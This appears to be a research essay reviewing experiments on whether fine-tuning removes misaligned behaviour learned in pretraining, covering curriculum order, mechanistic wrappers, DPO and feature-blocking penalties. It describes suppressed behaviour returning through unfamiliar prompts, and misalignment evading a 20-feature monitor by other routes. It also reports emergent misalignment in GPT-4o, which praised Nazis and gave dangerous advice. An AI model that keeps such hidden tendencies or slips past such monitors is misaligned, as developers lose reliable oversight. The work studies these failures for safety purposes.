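During balanced pretraining, about 40% of the free samples broke a rule, the same as the share of misaligned sentences in the data. During imbalanced pretraining, the rate rose as that share rose. The next-token loss should produce both results. After fine-tuning, the rate was close to zero under both curricula, with a negligible difference between them.

The elicitation prompts gave a different result. At the end of pretraining, P(Misaligned) was at similar levels under the two curricula. Fine-tuning lowered it under both, but clearly further in the models that had trained on the imbalanced curriculum. The difference was statistically significant across the 20 models of each kind. (Bruijns and colleagues plot the elicitation scores but do not state them as numbers.)

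| Measurement | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Free samples, balanced | about 0.4 | close to zero |
| Free samples, imbalanced | had risen with the share in the data | close to zero |
| Elicitation prompts, balanced | similar to imbalanced | lower, but clearly above imbalanced |
| Elicitation prompts, imbalanced | similar to balanced | lowest |

It is fairly clear that the difference between the models came from the order in which they saw the misaligned data, because they had the same architecture, training sentences, fine-tuning and total exposure to misaligned data. A better starting point can't explain the imbalanced models' advantage, because when fine-tuning began they had just trained on data that was up to 80% misaligned, wrote more rule-breaking sentences than the balanced models, and did no better on the elicitation prompts.

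It is a little surprising that the balanced and imbalanced models had such similar elicitation scores before fine-tuning. A rough count from the sampling proportions suggests that sentences that got as far as Alice's job gave the wrong one somewhat more than half the time in the balanced data, and nearly nine times in ten by the end of the imbalanced curriculum. If the models had simply matched the latest mixture in every context, the imbalanced ones should have scored much worse. Perhaps they memorised many of the late misaligned sentences, so their predictions for unfamiliar sentences about Alice changed less. That would also fit the free samples, if those mostly resembled the training data, but the experiment does not test this explanation directly.

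P(Misaligned) fell under both curricula, even on prompts that appeared nowhere in the training data. This rules out the most pessimistic reading of fine-tuning, that it changes only what a model tends to write about and not how it responds to a triggering prompt. The drop also required fairly few examples. If the five rules were about equally common, the 400 explicitly aligned sentences included around 80 for each, and the condition came before the feature it restricts in only about half of those. In the terms of Ren and Sutherland's analysis, the kernel between the training sentences and the new prompts was large enough to transfer at least part of the correction.

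But the size of that part depended on pretraining, and neither the free samples nor the training loss revealed it. Bruijns and colleagues report that the loss during fine-tuning followed similar paths under the two curricula. A developer who watched the loss and then read 500 samples would have had no reason to prefer one model over the other. In this experiment, networks that fit the fine-tuning data about equally well did differ elsewhere, which the mathematics had neither established nor ruled out.

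Bruijns and colleagues found the same advantage for the imbalanced curriculum with other rule systems and larger data sets. They also traced part of this advantage to the network's first layer, which passes information about the name to the point where the model predicts the job.

### Why the free samples looked alike

The earlier arithmetic about rare contexts explains only part of the gap between the measurements, because sentences that trigger a rule are not rare here. Half of the fine-tuning sentences were explicitly aligned, so each contained both a rule's condition and the feature that rule restricts. The condition came first in about half of those. If a model reproduced the fine-tuning data, about a quarter of its sentences would therefore reach the kind of point that an elicitation prompt tests.

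So the free samples dilute this kind of failure by a factor of about four. If one model gets the restricted feature wrong 4% of the time at such points and another 1% of the time, the first will produce about five rule-breaking sentences in 500 and the second about one, ignoring sentences where the features come in the other order. Both rates look like zero on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. Counting the errors across 20 models per curriculum, or 10,000 sentences, would still reveal the difference, but a developer usually has only one model to test.

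Dilution may be only part of the explanation. The contexts that a model produces for itself probably resemble its training sentences more than the elicitation prompts do. Each model saw the same 800 neutral and explicitly aligned sentences hundreds of times during training. If it then mostly writes similar sentences, its free samples rarely put Alice in contexts that the training data didn't cover, whereas the elicitation prompts test the rule in exactly those contexts. One could check this by counting how many free samples repeat long stretches of training sentences, or by scoring the model at every point in its own samples where a rule applies and comparing that score with its score on the elicitation prompts.

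The two explanations have different practical consequences. If dilution explains the gap, more samples will close it, and the failure rate in free samples is a fair guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. If unfamiliar contexts explain it, more samples from the same model will help little, because they will still leave out the situations in which the model fails, which users will create when they write their own prompts.

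An average over 250 prompts can hide a similar difference. A score of 0.1 might mean that the model gives the wrong token a 10% probability after every prompt, or that it almost always produces the wrong token after 25 prompts and never after the rest. In the first case, fine-tuning has corrected the model evenly across prompts, but incompletely. In the second, it has missed some contexts, and someone who wrote a prompt of that kind would see little effect from it. The scores for individual prompts would show which case is closer to the truth.

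### A remaining habit, or a rule only half learned

When the model gives Alice the wrong job, the error may not come from the misaligned data. A model never trained on a rule-breaking sentence could also make Alice a doctor in an unfamiliar context, because it had not learned how generally the rule applies. Some errors of this kind would be unsurprising, since there are only about 40 sentences per rule in the relevant order and hundreds of thousands of possible contexts. The wrong answers would look much the same in both cases, because a misaligned sentence about Alice can give her any job except builder, and so can a wrong guess.

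Bruijns and colleagues write that models which seem well-behaved may have failed to "robustly internalize" the rules. This is a claim about incomplete learning, which is compatible with a retained misaligned tendency but does not require one. The balanced models might score worse because the misaligned sentences taught them to give Alice other jobs, and fine-tuning left some of that in place. Or the constant mixture of good and bad examples might have kept them from ever forming a general rule about Alice, so that fine-tuning had less to build on. The imbalanced models saw the rules early, in nearly clean data, and could have formed a general rule before the misaligned sentences became common.

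The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, though it makes little difference to someone using the model, since Alice gets the wrong job either way. If the model learned the rule too narrowly, the failure should shrink as the aligned examples cover more contexts. If the failure is instead a habit from pretraining, new examples might only suppress it, and it might return quickly under further training.

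The main comparison does not distinguish between these readings, because both groups of models trained on the same amount of misaligned data. It shows that the balanced models ended up further from the rules than the imbalanced ones, but a test of removal also needs a model trained without any rule-breaking sentences, which this comparison lacks. That model's score on the same 250 prompts would show how much of the remaining P(Misaligned) is ordinary error.

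## How far the result holds under other rules and training orders

Bruijns and colleagues varied the five hand-written rules, the small set of 1,200 sentences and the two training schedules, and the advantage of the imbalanced curriculum persisted. One of the extra schedules also shows that a model can look better than another before fine-tuning and worse after it.

### Random rules and larger data sets

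To test other rule systems, Bruijns and colleagues drew the rules at random and gave each of the nine features 15 possible values instead of 4. They needed more values because each condition could appear in only one rule and the largest systems had 40 rules. Four values per feature allow only 36 conditions, while 15 allow 135.

Each run used its own randomly generated rules. A rule paired a condition, such as a name, with a required value for another feature, and several rules could require the same value. Rules could also chain, as when Alice must be a builder and builders must live in Paris. The original five rules contain no chains, but in a random set of 40, about a dozen would require a value that is another rule's condition.

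The number of rules ranged from 5 to 40, and the number of training sentences grew with it. The rest of the training stayed the same, including the 1,200 sentences per epoch, so a model with a larger data set trained on each sentence less often.

In every setting, the two curricula reached similar elicitation scores by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning then worked clearly better after the imbalanced one. The smallest setting is close to the original experiment, except that each of the 20 runs had different rules, so the advantage is unlikely to have come from anything peculiar to Alice, cranes and tennis. In separate runs, Bruijns and colleagues varied the learning rate (the size of each training step), the number of layers (from one to eight) and the batch size, one at a time, and report the same advantage over a range of values.

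These experiments test whether fine-tuning corrects models better after the imbalanced curriculum than after the balanced one. They do not establish how much misalignment survives fine-tuning in general, because the amount changes with the setting. Even the scale changes, since a model that guesses evenly among the possible jobs gets Alice's job wrong 75% of the time when there are four and 93% of the time when there are 15. One could reasonably expect the imbalanced curriculum to give the better result in another small language of this kind, but not predict whether that model would fail on 1% of prompts or 20%.

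### Three more schedules

Bruijns and colleagues tested three more pretraining schedules under the original rules. One kept the share of misaligned sentences at 5%, another kept it at 80%, and the third lowered it from 80% to 5%, the reverse of the imbalanced curriculum. All the models then had the same fine-tuning.

| Share of misaligned sentences | Appearances of each misaligned sentence | Elicitation failures before fine-tuning | Elicitation failures after fine-tuning |
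|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 120 | low | low |
| Rising from 5% to 80% (imbalanced) | 960 | similar to constant 40% | about as low as constant 5% |
| Constant 40% (balanced) | 960 | similar to rising | clearly above rising |
| Falling from 80% to 5% | 960 | below rising | about as high as constant 80% |
| Constant 80% | 1,920 | high | high |

(The appearances follow from the sampling proportions, assuming that the falling schedule is an exact mirror image of the rising one.)

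During pretraining, free samples again followed the training mixture. Fine-tuning lowered their failure rate, with negligible differences between the schedules. The elicitation prompts revealed large differences that total exposure to misaligned sentences cannot explain. The rising models did about as well as the constant-5% models, although they had trained on each misaligned sentence eight times as often. The falling models did just as badly as the constant-80% models, although they had trained on each one only half as often.

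The constant schedules are harder to interpret because they differ in the amount of aligned data as well as misaligned data. Each aligned sentence appeared about 1,140 times during pretraining when 5% of the data was misaligned throughout, but only 240 times when 80% was. The constant-80% models may have done badly because they saw too few aligned examples. The rising and falling schedules avoid this problem because they contain the same sentences the same number of times and differ only in order.

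### The falling schedule

At the end of pretraining, the models trained on a falling share of misaligned data failed less often on the elicitation prompts than those trained on a rising share. This fits their recent data. If the falling schedule exactly mirrored the rising one, the misaligned share had been under 20% for the last 200 epochs, which is as long as fine-tuning lasted. After both groups were fine-tuned on the same rule-abiding sentences, the falling models failed more often than the rising ones. A developer who had used elicitation prompts to choose between the two pretrained models would have picked the one that fine-tuning improved less.

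The earlier count of the sentences that give Alice a job helps explain why the order could matter so much. When 5% of the training sentences are misaligned, about 90% of the sentences that give her a job make her a builder. At 40% misaligned, fewer than half do, but "builder" is still her most common job because the rest are spread over three alternatives. The switch happens at 60%, and at 80% "builder" is her *least* common job. So the falling models spent roughly their first 200 epochs on data in which "builder" was Alice's least common job, while the rising models trained on such data only in their last 200.

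After that late bad data, the rising models often gave Alice the wrong job in unfamiliar contexts. Yet fine-tuning restored the rule more fully in them than in the falling models, which had seemed to follow it better beforehand. One explanation is that the late data suppressed the rule the rising models had learned early but didn't remove it. If so, fine-tuning on good data could likewise suppress a bad tendency learned early without removing it.

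The experiment also fits a weaker explanation. Early clean data may have made the network better at using Alice's name to predict her job, which would help it learn any rule about her. One could test this by training both groups on a new rule that makes Alice a doctor. The rising models should learn the new rule faster if they are better at using her name, and more slowly if they still retain the old rule.

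Bruijns and colleagues conclude that early training has lasting effects that "cannot be easily reversed by later training or fine-tuning". *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already reported that image-recognition networks trained on degraded pictures early on never fully recovered, however long they then trained on clear ones.

But some of that damage depended on the training settings. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect with a standard image network whose learning rate shrank by 3% every epoch. Resetting the rate to its initial value when training switched to clear pictures removed much of the damage, apparently because the reduced rate had made it hard for the network to change. Bruijns and colleagues give a single learning rate and mention no decay, so decay probably didn't hold back the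 falling models. A higher rate during fine-tuning might still help them, but it might help less than it did with the pictures. Pawlak found that resetting the rate worked less well when the early damage affected only some classes of picture, and broken rules in an otherwise intact language look more like that case.

### Dilution and memorisation

Models trained on different schedules differ under the elicitation prompts but barely differ in free samples. A surviving tendency to break the rules is not the only possible explanation. Bruijns and colleagues do not report the estimates that follow, which are inferred from the design of the experiment.

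Half of the fine-tuning sentences trigger no rule. If free samples follow the same mix, these neutral sentences alone would make the failure rate in free samples about half the elicitation score. The order of the features lowers it to about a quarter, as estimated earlier. If the elicitation score were 0.20 after the falling schedule and 0.04 after the rising one, we would expect this fourfold dilution to give failure rates of 5% and 1% in free samples. Over 20 models of each kind, with 500 sentences per model, that is 500 failures against 100, which is not a negligible difference. If the real gap in elicitation scores is anywhere near this large, dilution cannot be the whole explanation, and the models must also break the rules less often in contexts they write themselves than in the held-out prompts.

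Memorisation could produce this pattern if the models mostly repeat training sentences when they write freely. They have more than enough capacity to memorise the training set. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random sequences, which a model can only memorise, and measured how much they stored. A transformer with the same depth and width as the models discussed here held about 4 million bits. Picking out one sentence from the 495 million that the grammar allows takes about 29 bits, so the training set of 1,200 sentences needs about 35,000 bits, less than 1% of that capacity.

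A model with spare capacity may not use it this way. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to do arithmetic with remainders. Some had more than enough capacity to memorise the training examples but learned to solve new problems just as soon as the old ones. Whether a network memorised or generalised seemed to depend on which it could learn faster. But they also found that memorisation gets faster as the data takes up a smaller share of the network's capacity, and in the case considered here that share is tiny.

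In *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023), some networks memorised deliberately wrong answers in their training data and still solved every new problem correctly. A model can therefore make mistakes on sentences it has memorised without making them in new contexts, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study a simplified mathematical setting where most of the training labels follow a rule and the rest are random exceptions. They score the learner separately on applying the rule to new examples and on recalling the exceptions.

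The elicitation prompts provide only the first of these scores, because none of them appears in a training sentence. Measuring the second would require prompting the model with the 400 misaligned sentences, each cut off just before the token that breaks the rule. If a fine-tuned model still completed these with the original wrong jobs more often than it chose those jobs in new contexts, it would have kept something specific from the misaligned data. If it failed only in new contexts, a failure to generalise the rule would be the likelier explanation.

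The imbalanced models kept their advantage on the larger data sets, which involve less repetition and so leave less opportunity to memorise. The advantage therefore probably does not depend on repeating the same 1,200 sentences hundreds of times. But the number of rules grew with the number of sentences. If the two grew in proportion, 40 rules would come with 9,600 sentences, and each rule would have no more examples than before. A sentence takes about 38 bits when each feature has 15 values, so the whole set would still fill less than a tenth of the network's capacity. A more informative experiment would keep the five original rules and add many more sentences, to see whether the remaining failures shrink.

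More data may not be enough to make models generalise. In another experiment, Bruijns and colleagues trained two-layer models on two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string or copying the last. The model reads four strings, each followed by the correct symbol for the same task, and must infer the task and apply it to a fifth string. When both tasks were equally common throughout training, only 22 of 100 models generalised to new sequences. When one task dominated at first, all 100 did. Even with new sequences generated for every epoch, so that there was no fixed set to memorise, none of 20 models trained on the balanced mix succeeded within 120 epochs, compared with 19 of 20 trained on the imbalanced one.

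A constant mixture of conflicting examples can therefore keep a network from finding the general solution even when the examples never repeat. This makes it more plausible that the balanced models never formed a general rule about Alice.

### The missing comparison model

All of these schedules include some misaligned sentences, and the constant 5% schedule comes closest to leaving them out. After fine-tuning, the rising models scored similarly to the constant 5% models, even though they had trained on each misaligned sentence about 840 more times. The prompts revealed no clear trace of this extra training, which is the best evidence for removal in this set of experiments. But the rising schedule also began at 5%, so if that early exposure left a lasting tendency, both groups would have it and comparing them would not reveal it.

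Unlearning researchers often train the comparison model that is missing here. *FAME* (2025), which tests methods for making a model forget fictional people, trains a "Gold" model on only the data the other models are supposed to remember.

A model pretrained without any misaligned data would not necessarily score best. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that a model pretrained with 10% toxic text was easier to steer away from toxicity than one pretrained on clean text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining only on safe data produced the least safe of the study's base models under ordinary sampling. In the synthetic language, a model that has never seen a wrong job for Alice might learn the rule more cleanly, or its training might do little to distinguish the rule from the many other regularities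 in the data.

### From toy rules to real norms

The networks in the synthetic-language experiments are tiny, and whether a sentence breaks a rule depends on a single token after a visible trigger word. Real misconduct can take many forms and develop over a long answer, and few norms reduce to an if-then rule. Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far their findings extend to larger models.

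They also used only one length of fine-tuning, 200 epochs, or 2,400 updates after 9,600 in pretraining. More updates might reduce the remaining failures, or might only help the model memorise the same 800 sentences better. Runs of different lengths, with and without new aligned sentences, would show which.

The best order of training data may also differ in other settings. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found that safety text helped a model with a billion weights keep refusing harmful requests through later training, but only if that text came last in pretraining. The two findings are compatible, because Lu and colleagues measured how well a good behaviour survived further training, while the elicitation prompts measure how well fine-tuning corrected a bad one. But a developer who moved all the good data to the start of pretraining because of the synthetic-language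 result could lose the protection that Lu and colleagues observed.

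## What remains inside the network

Researchers cannot tell from scores on elicitation prompts whether a model still has an internal link between Alice's name and the wrong jobs or never formed a general rule about her. They can look for such a link directly, because they can read and change every number in a network while it runs. Their experiments give good evidence that old abilities often survive fine-tuning, but much less evidence that the model still tends to use them.

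### Four ways to look inside

A transformer holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Attention lets the name "Alice" affect the prediction after "works as a". The values the network computes along the way are its activations.

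Ablation means disabling one part of the network, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many texts. If the model can no longer follow the Alice rule, it needed that part. If nothing changes, the part may be irrelevant, or another part may do the same job.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. Suppose the prompts differ only in the name, Alice or Bob. If activations copied from the Alice run make the model predict "builder" for Bob, they are enough to trigger the rule.

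A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. If researchers can train one to tell whether the text mentions Alice, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, even if the later layers don't use it.

Pruning deletes weights or neurons by setting them to zero. It is most informative when it brings back an old behaviour. Deleting a few neurons can hardly create a behaviour from scratch, so the mechanism behind it must have survived, and the deleted neurons must have been blocking it.

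### Two copying tasks and a refusal

Bruijns and colleagues used ablation and patching most fully in their copying experiment, where a two-layer model infers from four examples whether to copy the first or last symbol of a string. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model to refuse one of the two tasks. In 90% of the fine-tuning examples, the correct answer was a special refusal token, and the rest showed the permitted task with its usual answers. They included only models that had learned both tasks.

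Both groups learned to refuse. The models with balanced pretraining also refused the permitted task early in fine-tuning, then recovered. The models with imbalanced pretraining, which had mostly seen copy-last at first, rarely did so.

To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues went back to the pretrained models and replaced the output of the second layer's attention block with its average. Before this ablation, every model scored at least 90% on both tasks. Afterwards, the average scores were:

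| Pretraining | Copy-first accuracy | Copy-last accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 2.06% | 99.1% |
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |

The balanced models needed this block for both tasks. Without it, they scored about as well as a model that copied one end of the string at random. The imbalanced models needed it only for copy-first, where they scored 2.06% without it. A model that always copied the last symbol would get almost exactly their scores on both tasks, because the strings use 50 symbols and the first and last match by chance 2% of the time. The imbalanced models seem to have learned to copy the last symbol, then added a mechanism that overrides this habit when the examples call for the first. Removing the block seems to have disabled that mechanism and left the earlier habit in place.

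Patching gave similar results. Bruijns and colleagues changed the labels on the four examples to indicate the other task, then restored one part of the original activations at a time. In the balanced models, restoring the "keys" of the second attention block, which help determine the earlier tokens it draws on, recovered over 99% of the lost accuracy on both tasks. Restoring the input to the feed-forward block recovered almost nothing. In the imbalanced models, restoring the keys recovered 81% for copy-first but 39% for copy-last, while restoring the feed-forward input recovered 55% and 89%. Individual models varied widely around these averages.

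The two methods can give results that seem to conflict. When Bruijns and colleagues restored both the keys and the values (the information that attention passes on), the imbalanced models fully recovered copy-last, even though the ablation had shown they could do the task without second-layer attention. The block was sufficient for the task but not necessary, because another route existed. For the same reason, disabling the main route to a bad behaviour does not prove that the network has lost the behaviour.

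Refusal training then attached a new response to the components that already distinguished the tasks. Bruijns and colleagues copied activations from a prompt for the refused task into a run on the permitted one to see which would trigger a refusal. In the balanced models, the keys of the second attention block again did so. In the imbalanced models, the keys, the values and the feed-forward input all contributed. Where both tasks depended on a single pathway, refusal spread to the permitted task.

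Across many training settings, models with more specialised components refused the permitted task less, including the occasional balanced model that had developed separate pathways. The correlation was −0.70 in two-layer models, where specialisation accounts for about half of the variation, but only −0.21 in four-layer models, where it accounts for about 4%. These results are a poor basis for predictions about models with dozens of layers.

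### How the network applies the Alice rule

In the synthetic language, the model has to bring Alice's name from wherever it appears to the last token of the prompt, where it predicts her job. Bruijns and colleagues measured how much the last token attended to the token that triggers the rule. This attention was higher in the early layers under both curricula, and in the first layer it was significantly higher in the imbalanced models than in the balanced ones.

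They then set this attention weight to zero, in one layer at a time, and scaled up the others to compensate. Doing this in an early layer made the models break the rules more often, and the effect got progressively smaller in later layers. In the first layer, the increase was larger for the imbalanced models. Almost all completions stayed grammatical, so the ablation had removed information about the name without disrupting the model in general.

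The patching test used a prompt that triggers a rule and a second version with the triggering word changed so that the rule no longer applied. Copying the first attention block's output at the last token from the original prompt into the altered one made the model much more likely to give the answer that the rule requires. This effect was also stronger in the imbalanced models. They seem to apply the rule mostly in one place, and the balanced models across several layers.

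The order of the training data may matter because the first layer's attention weights settled earlier in pretraining than those of later layers. Under the imbalanced curriculum, they settled while most of the data still followed the rules. The models trained on a falling share of misaligned data may have done so badly because their first layer formed when that share was highest. But Bruijns and colleagues report these internal analyses only for the balanced and imbalanced models.

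These results concern how the models follow the rule. The errors after ablation do not show that a safety mechanism was hiding a bad habit, because a model that cannot use Alice's name has no reason to prefer "builder" and would often guess wrong even if it had never seen a misaligned sentence. A leftover habit of giving Alice the wrong job would also have to use her name, so removing some connection in the network would make "builder" more likely. The layer-by-layer ablations did not reveal such a connection, but they could have missed it if a single layer carries both the rule and the habit, since cutting that layer's link to the name would remove both.

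### Wrappers around old abilities

The idea that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place under a thin covering goes back to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, 2023). They define a capability as something a linear readout can extract from some layer of the network, whether or not it appears in the output. They call a small, localised change on top of a capability a "wrapper" if it makes the model behave as if the capability had changed.

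The researchers needed models whose abilities they knew exactly. They built some with Tracr, which compiles a program directly into the weights of a transformer. The program counted how often the letter *a* appears in a string. They also trained a network with about 3 million weights on strings from an artificial grammar, with counting letters among its tasks. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count *b* instead.

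Many of the fine-tuning sets contained a planted shortcut, a fixed difference between the two counts. In the grammar experiments there was always one more *b* than *a*, so a model could keep counting *a* as before and get the right answer with a wrapper that only adds one.

The fine-tuned models often behaved as if they could no longer count *a*. In the grammar-trained models that had seen little counting of *b* in pretraining, pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count *a* and damaged the ability to count *b*. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting *a* by over 60%, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained the shortcut. Linear probes could usually still recover the number of *a*'s from the middle of the network.

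Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on the original task, a step they call reverse fine-tuning. For comparison, they took a model that had learned to count *b* from the start and taught it to count *a*.

| Model | Training steps until it counts *a* reliably |
|---|---|
| Pretrained mainly on *a* but often on *b*, then fine-tuned on *b* | 100 to 1,000 |
| Pretrained almost only on *a*, then fine-tuned on *b* | about 3,000 |
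| Pretrained on *b*, never on *a* | about 4,500, and only at the higher learning rate |

Reviving the old skill in 3,000 steps is less impressive than the word "wrapper" suggests. The result comes from the setting where fine-tuning damaged that skill most, and earlier training in counting *a* reduced the number of steps needed there by only a third.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on tendencies. In pretraining, any of three tokens could be used to request a count of *a*. One of them was also used to request counts of other letters, and fine-tuning used only that token, always to request a count of *b*. Afterwards, the model failed to count *a* when the request used the fine-tuned token. It still counted *a* perfectly with either of the other two, provided that counting *b* had been common enough in pretraining. Phrasing the request in a way that the fine-tuning data lacked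 was enough to bring back the old behaviour, without any pruning or retraining.

### Stories with and without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with English text. They pretrained models with 91 million weights on children's stories, each with instructions such as "include a twist", and then tried to remove the ability to write twists. The simplest method was to fine-tune on stories without twists, which is equivalent to SFT on aligned data alone. A stricter method also added the request for a twist to stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore it. Finally, they again trained every model on stories with twists, along with a control model whose pretraining had contained none. The table gives the share of stories with a twist when the prompt asked for one, at the higher of two fine-tuning learning rates.

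| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories left out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Left out, and requests for twists paired with plain stories | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After fine-tuning on data without twists, the model still wrote them on request, 69% of the time at the lower learning rate. The data no longer contained requests for twists, so the correction had to generalize from other prompts, and much of it did not.

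After the stricter method, the fine-tuned model matched the control model exactly, at 12%, so the ability was gone by the test of triggering contexts. But the fine-tuned model regained the ability faster than the control model learned it, so it failed the relearning test. The percentages are rough, because nearly all of them are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each is based on about 16 stories. At that size, 56% versus 31% would be nine stories versus five. The training losses are firmer evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models predicted twist stories better than the control model ever did.

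Fine-tuning did remove a skill in one case. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled models at a very high learning rate, the models lost their old counting skill, and gentle reverse fine-tuning did not revive it. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying capabilities, but this applies to the usual practice of fine-tuning at a rate 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. Bruijns and colleagues give the same rate for both phases of the rule experiment with Alice, so it may lie outside that range, and its fine-tuning could have changed the network more deeply than a wrapper would.

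### Larger models

Preference training might reach the bad behaviour more directly, because it shows the model bad answers as well as good ones. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. It lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

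Lee and colleagues had already located vectors in the feed-forward weights that promote swear words and insults when activated. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, but small changes across the network shifted the activations away from the regions that trigger them. Lee and colleagues describe the toxic ability as bypassed, not removed, and they restored the toxic behaviour by making the vectors easier to trigger.

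The nearly unchanged weights are weak evidence that the old mechanism still worked, because every part of the network had barely changed, including the parts responsible for the improvement. The restored behaviour is much stronger evidence.

A similar problem affects comparisons of activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions, on four separate tasks, including refusing harmful requests. The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Chopra then passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Measured by these features, the similarity was as low as 0.557, and it was 0.707 for the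 refusal task. The effect of fine-tuning can look negligible by one measure and substantial by another, so we can't tell from either number how much of the old model remains.

Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly disrupts early layers, which would fit the importance of the first layer in the rule experiment. The evidence is that 30 features switched on or off in an early layer and 10 in a late one. But the method selects the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so these totals only mean that the early layer had three such directions and the late layer had one. Feature similarity for the safety task also fell further in the late layer than in the early one, contrary to the conclusion. Chopra did not test whether any bad behaviour survived.

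Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. After one epoch of training on incorrect financial advice, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers to 40% of their test questions, up from 0%.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of the model's 32 layers to find 20 features that controlled emergent misalignment. Strengthening some of these features and weakening others made the original model misbehave, and the opposite changes made the misaligned model behave better. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving any of the 20 features from its original level in the direction that caused misbehaviour. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, with little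 loss of coherence.

With longer training, the misalignment came back. Under a weaker penalty, the financial-advice model gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time after two epochs, and misalignment also gradually returned under stronger penalties. The penalty term stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features remained largely inactive and the model was producing the same behaviour by other means.

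Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced where in the network misalignment returned. It still returned when they froze all the layers after layer 20, so it did not require changes to those layers. When they replaced the activations at layer 20 with the original model's for each generated token, misaligned answers fell to 0%. The misaligned signal must therefore have been present by layer 20, in directions that the 20 features did not cover. They searched again and found other features there with about 60% of the first set's steering power. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower than blocking only the first.

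The model was still training on bad advice when it relapsed, so the relapse is not evidence that an old tendency had survived. It does show that inactive known features are weak evidence that a model is aligned. A developer who monitored only those 20 features would have seen nothing wrong, even though the model misbehaved on almost a third of the questions.

### From an ability to a tendency

A model that refuses to help with a burglary must distinguish that request from a question about changing one's own locks, so it has to represent the bad behaviour it avoids. If fine-tuning had erased every trace of the forbidden task from the copying models, they could not have identified which requests to refuse.

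Many probe results could show only that a network recognizes a behavior, not that it tends to produce it. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that was 94% accurate at telling whether a comment was toxic, but a content moderator needs to be able to tell this too. Jain and colleagues used probes to detect whether a story contained a twist. They reasonably argue that a model needs this ability to write twists, but a reader also needs it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this field, that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

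Interventions are stronger evidence, but they can exaggerate a model's bad tendencies. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could make the *original* Llama model misbehave by strengthening the right features, although it gave no misaligned answers on their test without such help. If being steerable into bad behaviour counted as a bad tendency, that model would have one, and so would nearly any model trained on descriptions of bad behaviour. Evidence of a remaining tendency should show that ordinary prompts activate the same features strongly enough to change the answer. Jain and colleagues' result with alternative request tokens meets this standard, because the old behaviour appeared in response to a prompt alone.

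A comparison model is as important here as in the behavioural tests. If a probe detects toxicity equally well in a fine-tuned model and in one that never had the bad habit, it has detected nothing specific to the habit. In the twist experiment, probes did worse on a control model that had never seen twists, and fine-tuning removed only a little of the information from the other models. Something specific to the earlier training therefore survived, though it could be knowledge of twists rather than an inclination to write them.

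For the Alice rule, a fairly small experiment could connect the internal evidence to the behaviour. Researchers would take a fine-tuned balanced model and find prompts where it still gives Alice the wrong job. They would patch activations from those prompts into similar ones where it correctly answers "builder", and look for a component whose activations reproduce the error. If ablating that component also corrected the answers to new prompts, without damaging the model's ability to use Alice's name or to make other people doctors, they would have found a mechanism that still produces the misaligned answer. Repeating the search in a model pretrained without rule-breaking sentences would show whether the mechanism came from the misaligned data or just produces ordinary errors.

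Researchers could then delete the route and train both models on rule-breaking sentences. If the fine-tuned model still relearned them faster than the other model, a trace of the old data must remain elsewhere in the network, and researchers would have to keep looking for it. The experiment would take little compute with models this small. In a large model, researchers would first have to find prompts that still trigger the behaviour.

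## Tests of large models with contextual cues

Researchers can more easily find prompts that trigger a leftover tendency if they planted the tendency themselves. They fine-tune a large model on bad examples, correct it with aligned data, and then ask it the same questions with and without a cue that resembles the bad examples. In the experiment closest to this design, the correction removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even when the cue was present. Much more misbehaviour remains in models trained on good and bad examples together, and aligned data can itself cause misbehaviour.

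### A planted tendency and a cue

The planted tendency is usually emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security holes, and the responses did not mention them. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

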